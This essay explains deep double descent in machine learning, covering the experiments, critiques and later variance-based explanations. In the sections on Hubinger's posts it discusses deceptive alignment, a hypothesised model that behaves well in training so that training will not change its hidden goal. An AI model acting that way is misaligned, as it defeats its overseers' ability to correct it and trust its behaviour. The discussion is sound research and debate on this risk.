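# Deep double descent and what it implies for inner alignment

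## How double descent was found, up to December 2019

Double descent is a pattern in how a machine learning model's error changes as the model gets larger. The error on new data falls at first, climbs to a peak at about the size where the model can only just fit its training data, and then falls again, often to a lower level than before. A similar curve can appear when one model trains for longer. Mikhail Belkin and three co-authors named the pattern in a paper first posted in 2018. In December 2019, a group from Harvard and OpenAI reported it in several standard neural networks of the day.

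Double descent became a topic in AI safety almost immediately, when Evan Hubinger's *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019) connected it to the risk that training produces systems with goals of their own. That connection depends on three claims: that the error peak is real, that training favours some of the solutions that fit the data over others, and that the favoured solutions are dangerous. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the experiments up to the end of 2019 mostly address the first.

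### Overfitting and interpolation

A model in machine learning is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the function gives the right answers on a collection of examples, such as the correct digit for each of several thousand scanned images. The model's error on these examples is called its training error, and its error on new examples from the same source is called its test error. Neural networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes many small steps, each changing the parameters to reduce the error on a sample of the data.

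Statistics textbooks explain test error through the bias-variance trade-off. Bias is the error that comes from a model too rigid to express the true pattern. Variance is the error that comes from sensitivity to which examples happened to land in the training set. For squared error the two add up:

$$\text{expected test error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{irreducible noise}$$

According to the bias-variance tradeoff, larger models have less bias and more variance, so a plot of test error against model size should be U-shaped. In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) say that Geman and colleagues measured this convincingly in 1992 for some simple methods, such as prediction from the nearest known examples. Geman's group claimed that variance also rises with the width of neural networks. But by 2018, Neal and colleagues could list several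 papers in which wider networks had lower test error.

In a blog post accompanying their paper *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) give a toy example in which they fit polynomials to noisy points from a cubic curve. A straight line misses many of the points, while a cubic does very well. A polynomial of degree 20 passes through every point, noise included, but does terribly everywhere else, which is textbook overfitting. A polynomial of degree 1,000 also passes through every point, but in their plot it stays quite close to the true curve.

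Interpolation means fitting the training data exactly or almost exactly, including any wrong labels. The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model and its training procedure are just able to interpolate. Beyond it, the model is overparameterized, which means that many different parameter settings fit the data equally well. Whatever makes training arrive at one of these settings rather than another is called the training method's inductive bias.

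The inductive bias in the polynomial example was sensitive to how the polynomials were scaled. A reader of the post noticed that the authors had used Legendre polynomials, whose standard scaling favours low-degree terms. With a different and equally natural scaling, the very high-degree fit overfitted badly. The authors agreed that the choice matters, but added that the rescaled fit at degree 10,000 was still a fairly smooth curve with narrow spikes, and had a much lower test error than the degree-20 one. Extra size therefore helped under both scalings, but by different amounts.

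The experiments often include label noise, meaning training examples with wrong labels. Researchers often introduce these deliberately by assigning labels at random. A model that interpolates has to reproduce the wrong labels along with the correct ones.

The safety terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, June 2019). A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that searches for actions or plans that score well on some internal goal. Inner alignment is the problem of making that goal match the training objective. Pseudo-alignment occurs when a mesa-optimizer behaves well in training but its goal differs from the training objective. Deceptive alignment is pseudo-alignment in which the model behaves well so that training will not change it.

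"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates pseudo-alignment with an agent trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward until the agent meets a blue door, so which goal it learns depends on inductive bias. This is why double descent, a finding about error curves, could interest people who worry about the goals of AI systems.

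### Belkin's curve

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the peak to experiments with linear classifiers on artificial data in 1989, followed by a first theoretical treatment in 1990 and curves on real data in 2000. Some of this early work found no peak for other linear methods, such as the support vector machine.

What Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, added was the claim that this is a general pattern, one that joins the textbook U to the modern habit of building networks far larger than the data seem to call for. Their cleanest experiment uses random Fourier features. Each feature is a wave of random direction and frequency over the space of inputs, and the model is a weighted sum of $N$ such waves:

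$$h(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k\, e^{\sqrt{-1}\,\langle v_k,\,x\rangle}$$

The random vectors $v_k$ stay fixed and training chooses only the weights $a_k$, by least squares, so the model is a two-layer neural network with a frozen first layer. Once $N$ exceeds the number of training examples $n$, infinitely many choices of weights fit the data exactly, and Belkin and colleagues take the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest weights.

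They ran this on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For small $N$ the test error followed the U. It then rose sharply to a peak at $N = 10{,}000$, the number of training examples, where the model could not classify digits at all. Past the peak it fell below the bottom of the U. The norm of the coefficients also peaked at the threshold and declined after it. The limiting case of infinitely many features did better than every finite model. Curves for photographs, speech and text had the same shape.

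Belkin and colleagues argue that a larger model can do better than a smaller one, even when both fit the training data perfectly, because a larger class of functions contains smoother functions that fit, and smoothness happens to suit these problems. They present this as a version of Occam's razor. The longer preprint, *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2019), illustrates the idea with two curves that pass through the same ten data points, which have a single input variable. One curve is made from 40 random ReLU features and the other from 4,000. (ReLU features are bent straight lines instead of waves.) The coefficient norm falls from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000, and the second curve is visibly smoother between the points.

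The preprint also contains a theorem for data without noise. Let $h^*$ be the true function, and let $h$ be any function from the limiting class that fits $n$ random samples of it exactly. With high probability, then,

$$\sup_{x}|h(x)-h^*(x)| < A\,e^{-B\,(n/\log n)^{1/d}}\,\big(\|h^*\|+\|h\|\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $A$ and $B$ are constants. The smaller the norm of $h$, the tighter the guarantee, and the minimum-norm solution has the tightest. This supports the direction of the argument and not much more. MNIST images have 784 dimensions, and with an exponent of 1/784 the bound hardly improves as data accumulate. It also does not cover wrong labels.

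### Doubts about the early evidence

The paper's case for generality also rested on other kinds of model, where the evidence was weaker. One experiment used decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of questions into "leaves", each with its own answer. A single tree can have no more leaves than there are training examples. To enlarge the model past that point, Belkin and colleagues switched from adding leaves to averaging more and more full-grown trees. They openly described the resulting measure of size as "hybrid". But averaging trees is well known to reduce test error, regardless of what happens at the threshold.

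Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, later reran the experiment with the two kinds of growth kept apart. When they fixed the number of trees and added leaves, error followed an ordinary U or levelled off. When they fixed the number of leaves and added trees, error fell and then levelled off. A second descent appeared only in the combined plot, where the horizontal axis switches from counting leaves to counting trees, and they could shift the peak or remove it by making the switch earlier. They found the same in Belkin's experiment with boosting, a method that adds small trees one after another to correct earlier errors. The critics are right on this point, and the tree experiments should not count as evidence for double descent.

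The evidence from the small neural networks is less clear. These networks had one hidden layer and were trained on 4,000 MNIST digits in ten classes, so the expected threshold was 40,000 parameters, or about fifty hidden units. Below the threshold, each network started from the weights of the next smaller one, while above it each started from random weights. Belkin and colleagues said they reused weights because small networks are hard to optimize, and without reuse the training error does not fall steadily with size. They also published a run in which every network started from random weights, and judged the double descent in it "still clearly discernible".

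Rohin Shah disagreed. In the 18 December 2019 issue of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety work for which he summarized research, he wrote that the small peak in that run looked to him as if it could be noise. He estimated from the plots that, at the threshold, networks with reused weights had a test loss of about 0.55 and an accuracy of about 80%, compared with roughly 0.35 and 85% for networks with random starts. Much of the peak's height therefore came from how the networks below the threshold were initialized.

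Shah had a similar complaint about the random Fourier features. He said that the preference for small coefficients applies only after the threshold, and that it is no surprise if such a preference lowers test error. This complaint is less convincing, because least squares has a single solution below the threshold, so a preference among solutions would have no effect there. And as Belkin and colleagues point out, when only the last layer is trained, SGD starting from zero reaches the minimum-norm solution without an added preference for small coefficients. The same procedure can therefore produce the whole curve.

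Belkin and colleagues suggested that practitioners had not regularly encountered the peak because it is narrow and easy to miss, and because common practices such as stopping training early hide it. They added that many networks were too small to reach it. Interpolating ImageNet, a collection of about a million images in a thousand classes, might take a billion parameters, more than many networks trained on it had. They wrote that the old U-shaped curve was the better guide for those networks.

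### Modern networks

The December 2019 paper, *Deep Double Descent*, by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, went looking for the peak in networks that people really used. It also replaced the count of parameters with a different measure of size. The effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure is the largest number of training examples on which it reaches near-zero training error. Write $T$ for the procedure, $S$ for a set of $n$ examples from a data source $D$, and $\epsilon$ for a small tolerance:

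$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\epsilon}(T) := \max\left\{\, n \;\middle|\; \mathbb{E}_{S\sim D^n}\big[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))\big] \le \epsilon \,\right\}$$

Here $T(S)$ is the model produced by training on $S$, and $\mathrm{Error}_S$ is its average error on the examples in $S$. The training procedure $T$ includes the network, the optimizer and the length of training, so training a network for longer raises its EMC without adding parameters. Harder or noisier labels lower the EMC.

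Nakkiran and colleagues then hypothesize three regimes. If the EMC is sufficiently smaller or larger than the number of examples $n$, any change that raises it will lower the test error. If the two are about equal, raising the EMC may lower or increase the test error.

The hypothesis is informal, as they acknowledge. They have no principled way to choose $\epsilon$ (they use 0.1), no definition of "sufficiently", and no account of how wide the critical zone in the middle should be. Almost any curve with one bump near the threshold would fit it. The hypothesis still has content because it predicts where the bump sits, and the experiments test that prediction fairly hard.

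The main experiment used ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The authors varied the width of the layers from very narrow up to the standard 64, gave 15% of the training images a random wrong label, and trained every network for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data. The training procedure was the same on both sides of the threshold, so the objections to Belkin's trees and small networks do not apply. As width increased, test error fell, rose and fell again, peaking at about the width where training error reached zero.

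The peak also moved as the hypothesis predicts. Adding label noise, training examples, or randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images makes a training set harder to fit, and each change moved the peak towards larger networks. Parameter count alone doesn't explain the shift, because the networks had not changed.

Because longer training raises the EMC, a single network should be able to cross the threshold while it trains. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with ResNet18s and 20% label noise. Test error kept falling in small networks, which never reach zero training error. In medium-sized networks, which barely reach zero training error, test error fell and then rose, so stopping partway would have been best. In large networks it fell, rose and fell again. In some runs the final test error was lower than the first minimum, so stopping at the first sign of overfitting would have produced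 a worse model. The paper's table of experiments lists these peaks over training time only for settings with label noise.

The oddest result in "Deep Double Descent" is that training on more data can make a model worse. The paper compares Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, trained to translate German into English on either 4,000 or 18,000 samples. The larger dataset generally lowered the curve of test loss against model size, but it also moved the peak to the right, because fitting 18,000 samples takes a larger model. At some intermediate sizes, this shift outweighed the general improvement, and the model trained on 18,000 samples did worse, even without added label noise.

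Nakkiran and colleagues offer only an intuition for the cause. At the threshold, effectively one model fits the data, and forcing it to fit even slightly wrong labels ruins it everywhere. Past the threshold, many models fit, and they write in their blog post that SGD finds one that absorbs the noise and still predicts well "for reasons we don't yet understand". One experiment is consistent with their explanation of the threshold. Combining the answers of five networks by vote, each trained on separately drawn noise, helped most near the threshold, which would be expected if networks there are unusually sensitive to the noise.

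### Clean labels and early stopping

Much of this effect depends on the wrong labels, but not all of it. When ResNet18s are trained on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, test error only plateaus near the threshold, and the plateau grows into a peak as label noise increases. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, test error peaks even with clean labels, as it does for the translation models. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the work that without label noise the peak is "smaller and easy to miss".

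Nakkiran and colleagues think label noise matters because it stands in for misspecification, a mismatch between the true pattern and what the network can express. In their hypothetical, the wrong labels come from a fixed rule that looks random to the network. An ideal predictor that knew the rule would make no extra mistakes, but the network's error curve would look the same. Shah replied in the *Alignment Newsletter* that he was unsure what misspecification means for networks like these. The CIFAR-100 result does show that artificial noise is not necessary for double descent.

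Early stopping, which halts training once error on held-out data stops improving, is the more serious limit in practice because so many people use it. Double descent usually disappears when training stops at the best possible point. The authors regard this as consistent with their hypothesis, because a network stopped early never reaches zero training error, so its EMC stays below the number of examples. They found one exception: for ResNet18s on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, the peak over model size survived even optimal stopping. They never saw extra data do harm under optimal stopping, although they knew of no reason why it could not. Other safeguards are less reliable, and the peak also appeared in networks trained with weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters.

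Shah had read Belkin's paper earlier and dismissed it. After these experiments, he wrote that he had been wrong and that "there is something real going on", and he asked how the machine learning community had seen promise in an idea he had rejected. He still doubted that the result would apply to networks trained in the usual way, mainly because of the label noise in the experiments.

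## Hubinger's argument about inner alignment and the first objections, 2019 to 2021

Evan Hubinger published *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* on the day Nakkiran and colleagues released their paper. Most of the post walks through the experiments, and the safety argument takes up a single paragraph. When Rohin Shah asked him at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, why exactly he thought double descent was so important, Hubinger realized that he had not fully explained it. On 18 December he posted a follow-up under his username, *Inductive biases stick around* (evhub, 2019). Together, the two posts argue as follows:

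1. Past the interpolation threshold, all models fit the training data equally well.
2. Larger models past the threshold still do better on new data. Since they don't fit the training data any better, the gain must come from SGD's inductive bias.
3. That bias is roughly a preference for simplicity, so the larger models are simpler than the smaller ones that also fit.
4. Mesa-optimizers are "simple, compressed policies", so a bias towards simplicity favours them. It also favours simple proxy goals, which go along with the training objective during training but are easier to represent.
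5. Making models larger therefore does not remove the pressure towards mesa-optimizers and pseudo-alignment, and there may be pressure towards deceptive alignment too.

A policy is the rule a model uses to turn inputs into actions. An optimizer is considered compressed because one general search procedure can replace many separately stored responses.

The step to deception is the most tentative. Hubinger gives it one sentence, which relies on earlier arguments about two idealized cases: the universal prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, and the smallest circuit that performs a given task. Those arguments suggest that the selected program or circuit might itself contain something with its own goals. Neither case is a neural network trained with SGD, and the double descent experiments provide no evidence about whether the arguments apply to such networks. The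 first post also claims that training favors fast computations, but error curves give no evidence of that, and the follow-up argues from simplicity alone.

### The prior and the data

Hubinger wrote the follow-up against what he saw as a myth, that simplicity will stop mattering as machine learning gets more powerful. The idea has a respectable source in Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian gives each hypothesis $h$ a prior probability before seeing any data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the data $D$ if $h$ is true, and rescaling gives the posterior. For two hypotheses,

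$$\log\frac{P(h_1\mid D)}{P(h_2\mid D)}=\log\frac{P(D\mid h_1)}{P(D\mid h_2)}+\log\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

The likelihood term usually grows as data accumulate, while the prior term stays fixed, so with enough data the prior hardly matters. Hubinger had heard people conclude that inductive biases, which act as the prior in machine learning, would become negligible as datasets and models grew. He answered that past the interpolation threshold, all further gains come from the implicit prior. The equation supports his claim when two models give identical answers on every training example, because the likelihood term is then zero however many examples there are, and only the prior separates the models.

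Shah replied that adding data to a fixed model weakens the influence of the bias, while enlarging the model on a fixed dataset strengthens it, because there are more candidate models to choose from with the same information. Which effect is stronger when both grow is an empirical question, and Shah already expected the effect of data to be stronger in powerful systems.

He also thought that the case for mesa-optimization should not depend on any of this. Humans, he wrote, have too few parameters to fit all their data, yet they still count as mesa-optimizers. The maze agent in "Risks from Learned Optimization" also supports his view. Its two candidate goals perform equally well on every training maze, whatever the size of the network, so inductive bias matters there with or without double descent. Double descent was supposed to add evidence about the direction of that bias, and that evidence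 depends on what "simpler" means.

### What "simpler" means

Hubinger took the idea from a passage by Belkin and colleagues, which he quoted in his first post, but his edits removed every mention of what they meant by simple. He left out a sentence that names the bias suited to their problems, "the regularity or smoothness of a function", as measured by a norm. They wrote that choosing the smoothest function that fits the data is a form of Occam's razor, and he changed the subject of that sentence to "[The inductive bias]". He also cut the norm from a passage that called functions simpler because of their smaller norm. His brackets show that he had edited the quotation, and he may only have wanted to spare readers the technicalities.

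Their evidence fits only the narrower meaning, and they found the falling norm in models with random features. For networks where training adjusts every layer, they wrote only that the results were compatible with a conjectured bias towards small norms.

In a comment on *Inductive biases stick around*, John Maxwell proposed that people stop saying "simple" and specify whether they meant smoothness or description length. His examples show that a function can be smooth without having a short description, and the reverse. A random walk is smooth in the sense that it moves by small steps, but describing it takes a long list of those steps. A tall square wave can be described in a few words but is not smooth. Penalizing large weights makes a network smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights to fewer digits shortens the description without making the network smoother.

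This is a serious problem for the argument, because mesa-optimizers are supposed to be simple in the sense of having a short description. If SGD is biased towards smoothness, that doesn't show whether it finds them. Maxwell added that a bias towards compressible functions would not be enough either, because mesa-optimizers and the functions SGD finds could be separate subsets of the compressible functions. He also suspected that agents come from the act of compressing. A network might compute a smooth function that could in principle be rewritten as one general method, but that gives no reason to expect the network to apply the method in a very unfamiliar situation.

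Maxwell expected description length to matter in the long run, since an advanced AI would need to eliminate redundancy in its thinking to stay competitive. He doubted that SGD already favored shorter descriptions, though he was less confident of this for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly.

Hubinger had conceded part of this in advance. He did not think that larger models have lower Kolmogorov complexity, because their weights contain a lot of noise, but he suspected that they would if one could count only the "essential complexity". He offered no way to measure that, so nobody could check the claim. In a footnote he reasoned that if two hypotheses fit equally well and one generalizes better, then by Occam's razor that one must be simpler. This assumes what the argument needs to show. It also has counterexamples, such as an average of many decision trees, which often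 predicts better than a single tree although it takes longer to describe. A commenter on the first post suggested that wide networks might work similarly, by memorizing the training set in many different ways and averaging the results, in which case a larger network would do better without being simpler.

Hubinger was open about not knowing what SGD's bias is, and called this the most important question left unanswered. He discussed two candidates:

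- **Flat minima.** Keskar and colleagues had proposed that SGD tends to jump out of narrow valleys in the training loss and settle in broad ones, which generalize better.
- **Lottery tickets.** Frankle and Carbin had proposed that a large network is likely to contain, by chance, small subnetworks that are already well placed to learn the task. Hubinger guessed that a network at the threshold has to use its full capacity, while a larger one can rely on these lucky subnetworks.

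Maxwell thought a bias towards short descriptions was especially doubtful if the flat-minima account was right. A commenter called interstice later suggested that the two might be connected, because parameters in a flat minimum need less precision and so can be written down with fewer digits. Interstice acknowledged that this works only if the mapping from parameters to functions is fixed.

Another commenter pointed to a proof that wide ReLU networks with random weights are biased towards simple functions. The proof covers networks that classify strings of $n$ bits, and it measures simplicity by how many bits must change before the classification changes. On average, the nearest string with a different classification differs by at least about $\sqrt{n/(2\pi\log n)}$ bits. This measure is closer to smoothness than to description length, and the result is about untrained networks.

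Matthew Barnett asked whether Hubinger's claim meant that a human's model of a dog is simpler than an image classifier's. Hubinger said probably not, because the human brain has learned from far more data. He wrote that double descent "definitely" shows that, among models with zero training error on a fixed dataset, larger ones are simpler. He thought it also showed a broader tendency of larger models to find simpler solutions. He had originally ended the post by writing that larger models generalize better because they are actually simpler. He then changed this to say that they can do so "not just by fitting the data better, but also by being simpler".

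### Why the bias would fail at the threshold

Shah raised a separate difficulty in the *Alignment Newsletter*. Hubinger shared the intuition of Nakkiran and colleagues that SGD has almost no choice of models at the threshold. But Shah wrote that whatever biases SGD towards models that generalize well operates throughout training, so it should have the same effect at the threshold.

Shah gave a clear answer for linear regression in the same issue, in his summary of a paper by Preetum Nakkiran. Suppose that the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_2$ and that the training set has two examples. The input $(-1, 3)$ has the label 3, which is one too high, and the input $(0, 1)$ has the label 0, which is one too low. The only coefficients that fit both examples perfectly are $(-3, 0)$, whose squared distance from the true coefficients $(1, 1)$ is 17. Without the second example, infinitely many pairs of coefficients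 fit, and gradient descent starting from zero arrives at the smallest pair, $(-0.3, 0.9)$, whose squared distance is only 1.7. The preference for small coefficients is the same in both cases, but it has no effect with two examples because only one pair fits.

Shah could see how something like this might explain peaks over model size and dataset size. Peaks over training time puzzled him more, because the network and the data stay the same during training. He found it rather implausible that SGD would memorize the noise in one way and then rearrange the weights to memorize it in a way that generalizes better, as the explanation would require.

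Hubinger replied in the comments on his first post that the set of reachable models grows during training, since more models can be reached in $n+1$ steps than in $n$. The threshold is where the fewest reachable models fit the data. He added that machine learning trains only on the loss, so the inductive bias only affects which of the models with equal loss training finds, and there are few of these at the threshold.

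Shah said that he would accept the story if that were true. But training usually includes explicit regularization throughout, such as a penalty on large weights. The experiments support Hubinger on this point, because Nakkiran and colleagues used no explicit regularization in most of their runs and the peak appeared anyway. Any bias in those runs had to come from somewhere else, such as the architecture or SGD itself. Shah allowed for this possibility, but he still wanted an explanation, which Hubinger's posts do not provide, of how such a bias could act as a tiebreaker and do nothing before the threshold.

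Shah considered one candidate explanation and rejected it. Common loss functions penalize confident mistakes very heavily, so early training might go entirely into getting answers right, and a weight penalty would take effect only later. He objected that a network can get past that stage very early, just by predicting how often each class occurs. He also gave a mathematical argument about ReLU networks with no bias terms (constants added at each layer). If such a network has $d$ layers, shrinking every weight by a factor $c$ multiplies all its outputs by $c^d$. The highest output stays the highest, so the penalty acting alone cannot change any classification. This argument is correct, but in real training the loss continues to act alongside the penalty, and together they can change which examples the network gets right.

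In his follow-up, Hubinger gave a Bayesian version of the same explanation. He imagined a learner that always selects the hypothesis with the highest posterior from a growing set. At first it finds hypotheses with increasingly high likelihood, and test error falls in a "likelihood descent". Near the threshold it starts to fit noise. After that the likelihood cannot improve further, so the learner finds hypotheses with higher prior probability, and test error falls again in a "prior descent".

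Shah pointed out that the posterior includes the prior from the start, so the first stage should improve both the fit to the data and the prior probability. A reasonable prior might even rule out memorizing the noise, in which case the learner would never reach a perfect fit. He thought someone could construct an example with two descents, but that they would not occur naturally in synthetic data. Hubinger accepted the point about the first stage for true Bayesian learners, but thought it plausible that current machine learning gives the prior too little weight compared with fitting the data. Shah agreed that this would explain the curve, but said it "itself needs explaining".

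The commenter FactorialCode wanted evidence before anyone discussed a Bayesian perspective. A proper Bayesian prediction averages over all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, whereas SGD produces a single model, so the double descent peak might be an artifact of choosing one. Another commenter later cited work by Andrew Gordon Wilson's group in which this averaging effectively eliminated double descent.

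### Early stopping

The commenter samsamoa objected that double descent appears only when people train for far longer than necessary. samsamoa said that everyone uses early stopping in realistic settings, and that performance then always improves with more data and bigger models. "Always" is slightly too strong, given the CIFAR-100 networks that still showed a peak with optimal early stopping, but the other experiments mostly support the claim.

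Hubinger answered in a direct message, which samsamoa posted in the thread. It made sense to him that early stopping would remove the peak, but he was more interested in double descent as evidence that bigger models are better because of their inductive biases as well as their capacity to fit larger datasets. samsamoa did not dispute that both things matter, but objected to the idea of a sharp change from one regime to the other, because both factors seemed to improve performance smoothly over the full range of sizes.

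This exchange weakens Hubinger's argument more than his reply suggests. He had attributed the gains past the threshold to the bias because all the models there fit the training data equally well, so nothing else could explain the difference. But networks whose training stops early fit their data to different degrees, so a larger one could do better because of a better fit, a better bias or both. Larger models may well have better biases, but we can no longer infer this from the error curve alone.

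Shah still doubted that double descent was common in realistic settings, and thought this might explain his disagreement with Hubinger. Hubinger had taken double descent to be real and concluded that larger models are simpler. Shah started from the belief that larger models are more complex, and concluded that "something crazy is happening with double descent".

### The LessWrong review

LessWrong, a forum with many discussions of AI alignment, holds an annual review in which users reassess older posts. Hubinger's first post, *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, came up in the review of 2019. One commenter on the post called double descent perhaps the most striking fundamental discovery in machine learning in 20 years. Another, who was not an expert, said that it had noticeably changed when they expected advanced AI to arrive.

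Several people especially valued the safety argument. One reviewer thought the key idea was that bigger models can be simpler, and explained it with an analogy to knobs. If you have too few knobs, each has to serve several purposes, which is messy and arbitrary, but with plenty of knobs you can do what you naturally want. Another saw strong evidence that SGD has something like a simplicity prior, which might encourage deceptive alignment. A user called orthonormal wanted the follow-up included as an addendum if the post was selected.

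The most critical reviewer complained that Hubinger had not made the limits of the evidence clear. Hubinger did explain that label noise exaggerates the peak, but a reader could easily miss that the colour plots of double descent in ResNet18s apply only to training sets with 15% label noise. The reviewer thought double descent should be treated as a plausible hypothesis about modern machine learning rather than a fact.

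According to *2019 Review* (Ray and habryka, 2021), 88 people voted on 116 posts. The more established users ranked "Risks from Learned Optimization" second. Neither of Hubinger's double descent posts made the top 15.

By then Shah had come to believe that double descent was real and could be explained by variance, which can rise and then fall as models grow while bias keeps falling. This did not make him more confident in Hubinger's conclusions, because he had been uncertain about the arguments in both posts from the start, almost regardless of whether double descent was real. He wanted to see the arguments rewritten around the variance explanation and guessed that they would not hold up, though he had not thought about it much. The critical reviewer later read the same research and also found the explanation persuasive, adding tentatively that the fall in variance with model size might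 be the "real story".

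## How the error peak has been explained, 2019 to 2026

Linear regression explains the error peak most clearly because everything in it can be calculated exactly. Adding one more example to the small calculation in Shah's newsletter extends it to the whole curve. The true coefficients are still $(1, 1)$, and the examples are added one at a time.

| Examples so far | New input | Label | Fitted coefficients | Squared coefficient error | Smallest non-zero singular value |
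|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (-1, 3) | 3 (one too high) | (-0.3, 0.9) | 1.70 | 3.16 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 (one too low) | (-3, 0) | 17 | 0.30 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1 (correct) | (0.64, 1.09) | 0.14 | 1.00 |

The first two rows are Shah's. The error peaks where the number of examples equals the number of coefficients. With the third example, no pair of coefficients fits all the labels, so the least-squares fit is a compromise. The third label is correct, but the error would have fallen even if it were wrong. The squared error would have been 0.43 with a label one too high and 1.65 with a label one too low.

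The singular values in the last column show the cause. They measure how much the training inputs vary along each of several perpendicular directions. The first two inputs point in nearly the same direction, so they hardly vary along one of the perpendicular directions. To fit the labels there, the regression must divide by 0.30, which more than triples any label error in that direction. This division accounts for almost all of the 17.

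Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, give the general formula. Let $\hat y$ be the prediction for a new input $x$ and $y^*$ the prediction of the best possible linear model. Up to the threshold,

$$\hat y - y^* = \sum_r \frac{1}{s_r}\,(x\cdot v_r)\,(u_r\cdot E)$$

where $s_r$ is the singular value for direction $v_r$, $E$ lists the best model's errors on the training labels, and $u_r$ picks out the part of $E$ that affects that direction. Past the threshold there is a second term, for the directions in which the training inputs do not vary at all. A large peak needs three things at once: a small singular value, label errors that line up with it, and new inputs that vary in that direction.

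The smallest singular value tends to be lowest at the threshold because each new example mostly overlaps with earlier ones, so the one that reaches the threshold usually adds only a little variation in the last direction not yet covered. The minimum-norm solution gives no weight to that direction until an example varies along it, and further examples add more variation. Schaeffer and colleagues found a sharp spike at the threshold in three real datasets, on life expectancy, Californian housing and diabetes. The spike disappeared when they removed any one of the three factors.

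The errors in $E$ can come from misspecification as well as random noise, though misspecification is easier to pin down for linear models than for the networks that had puzzled Shah. Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021), in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, show that when the features are independent and Gaussian, any features left out of the model act exactly like extra label noise. A peak can therefore appear even if every label is correct. They also point out that interpolation alone does not produce a peak. A method that fits the data without dividing by small numbers can avoid one, as a dimensionality-reduction method in their survey does.

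### How far the error falls again

In 2019, *Two models of double descent for weak features* proved for two simple models that the expected error is infinite around the threshold and falls again beyond it. A textbook-style formula in Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, covers the case of independent Gaussian features with equal variance. Let $\gamma = p/n$ be the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, $r^2$ the squared length of the true coefficient vector, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise. For large $p$ and $n$, the test error beyond the unavoidable noise approaches

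$$R = \begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, & \gamma<1\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac{1}{\gamma}\right)+\sigma^2\,\dfrac{1}{\gamma-1}, & \gamma>1 \end{cases}$$

The terms with $\sigma^2$ are variance. The term with $r^2$ is bias, which appears because $n$ examples reveal only $n$ of the $p$ directions. With $r^2 = 4$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the formula gives:

| Parameters per example | Bias | Variance | Total |
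|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10.00 | 10.36 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 0.11 | 3.71 |

Past the threshold, the error never falls below 3 and then climbs towards 4, the error of a model that always predicts zero. Any model with fewer than 0.75 parameters per example does better than the best overparameterized one. Small models do better in this example because models of every size have all the relevant features, so adding more doesn't help.

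Extra features help when they carry information that the smaller model lacked. Dar and colleagues simulated regressions with 32 examples and up to 128 features. When the features were poorly matched to the problem, so that each carried a little of the signal, the overparameterized models clearly did best. In another simulation, most of the signal lay in directions where the inputs varied little. The error still peaked and fell again, but it was lowest before the threshold. The minimum-norm preference is the same in all these cases, so whether it helps depends on the data.

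### Variance in neural networks

The linear calculation does not carry over directly to deep networks. In November 2026, Huang and Deng wrote in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that theorists can describe the peak rigorously for linear regression, random features and kernel methods (which compare new inputs with the training examples), but that a complete theory for deep networks "remains elusive". Researchers can still measure which part of the error causes the peak.

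*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) measured bias and variance separately in image-recognition networks of different widths. As the networks became wider, bias fell steadily, as the textbooks predict, but variance rose and then fell. Total error has a peak only where the rise in variance outweighs the fall in bias. In most of the experiments, bias was larger than variance, and total error kept falling. This account, which persuaded Shah, helps explain why practitioners seldom see the peak and why wrong labels, which add variance, make it much easier to find.

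Simulations by Dar and colleagues suggest how the steady fall in bias can be consistent with the linear formula, where bias rises past the threshold. The researchers split bias into the error from missing features, which shrinks as the model grows, and the error from having too few examples to learn all the coefficients, which increases. In their main example, the first error shrank more than the second increased, so bias fell overall.

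The measurements do not explain why variance falls in wide networks. Neal and colleagues had found in 2018 that one part of the variance, the part that comes from the randomness of training itself, shrinks with width once networks are overparameterized. The measurements are also of limited use for Hubinger's argument, because low variance only means that networks from different training runs produce similar outputs. They could all have learned a function that takes a very long program to describe.

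### What the horizontal axis measures

Curth and colleagues could easily make their case with Belkin's trees, where the axis visibly switches from one measure of model size to another. Linear regression is a harder case because the experimenter only ever adds features. Curth and colleagues prove that past the threshold, the minimum-norm solution with $p$ features gives the same predictions as ordinary least squares with only $n$ features, each a combination of the original ones. In effect, the method constructs these combinations using only the inputs, not the labels.

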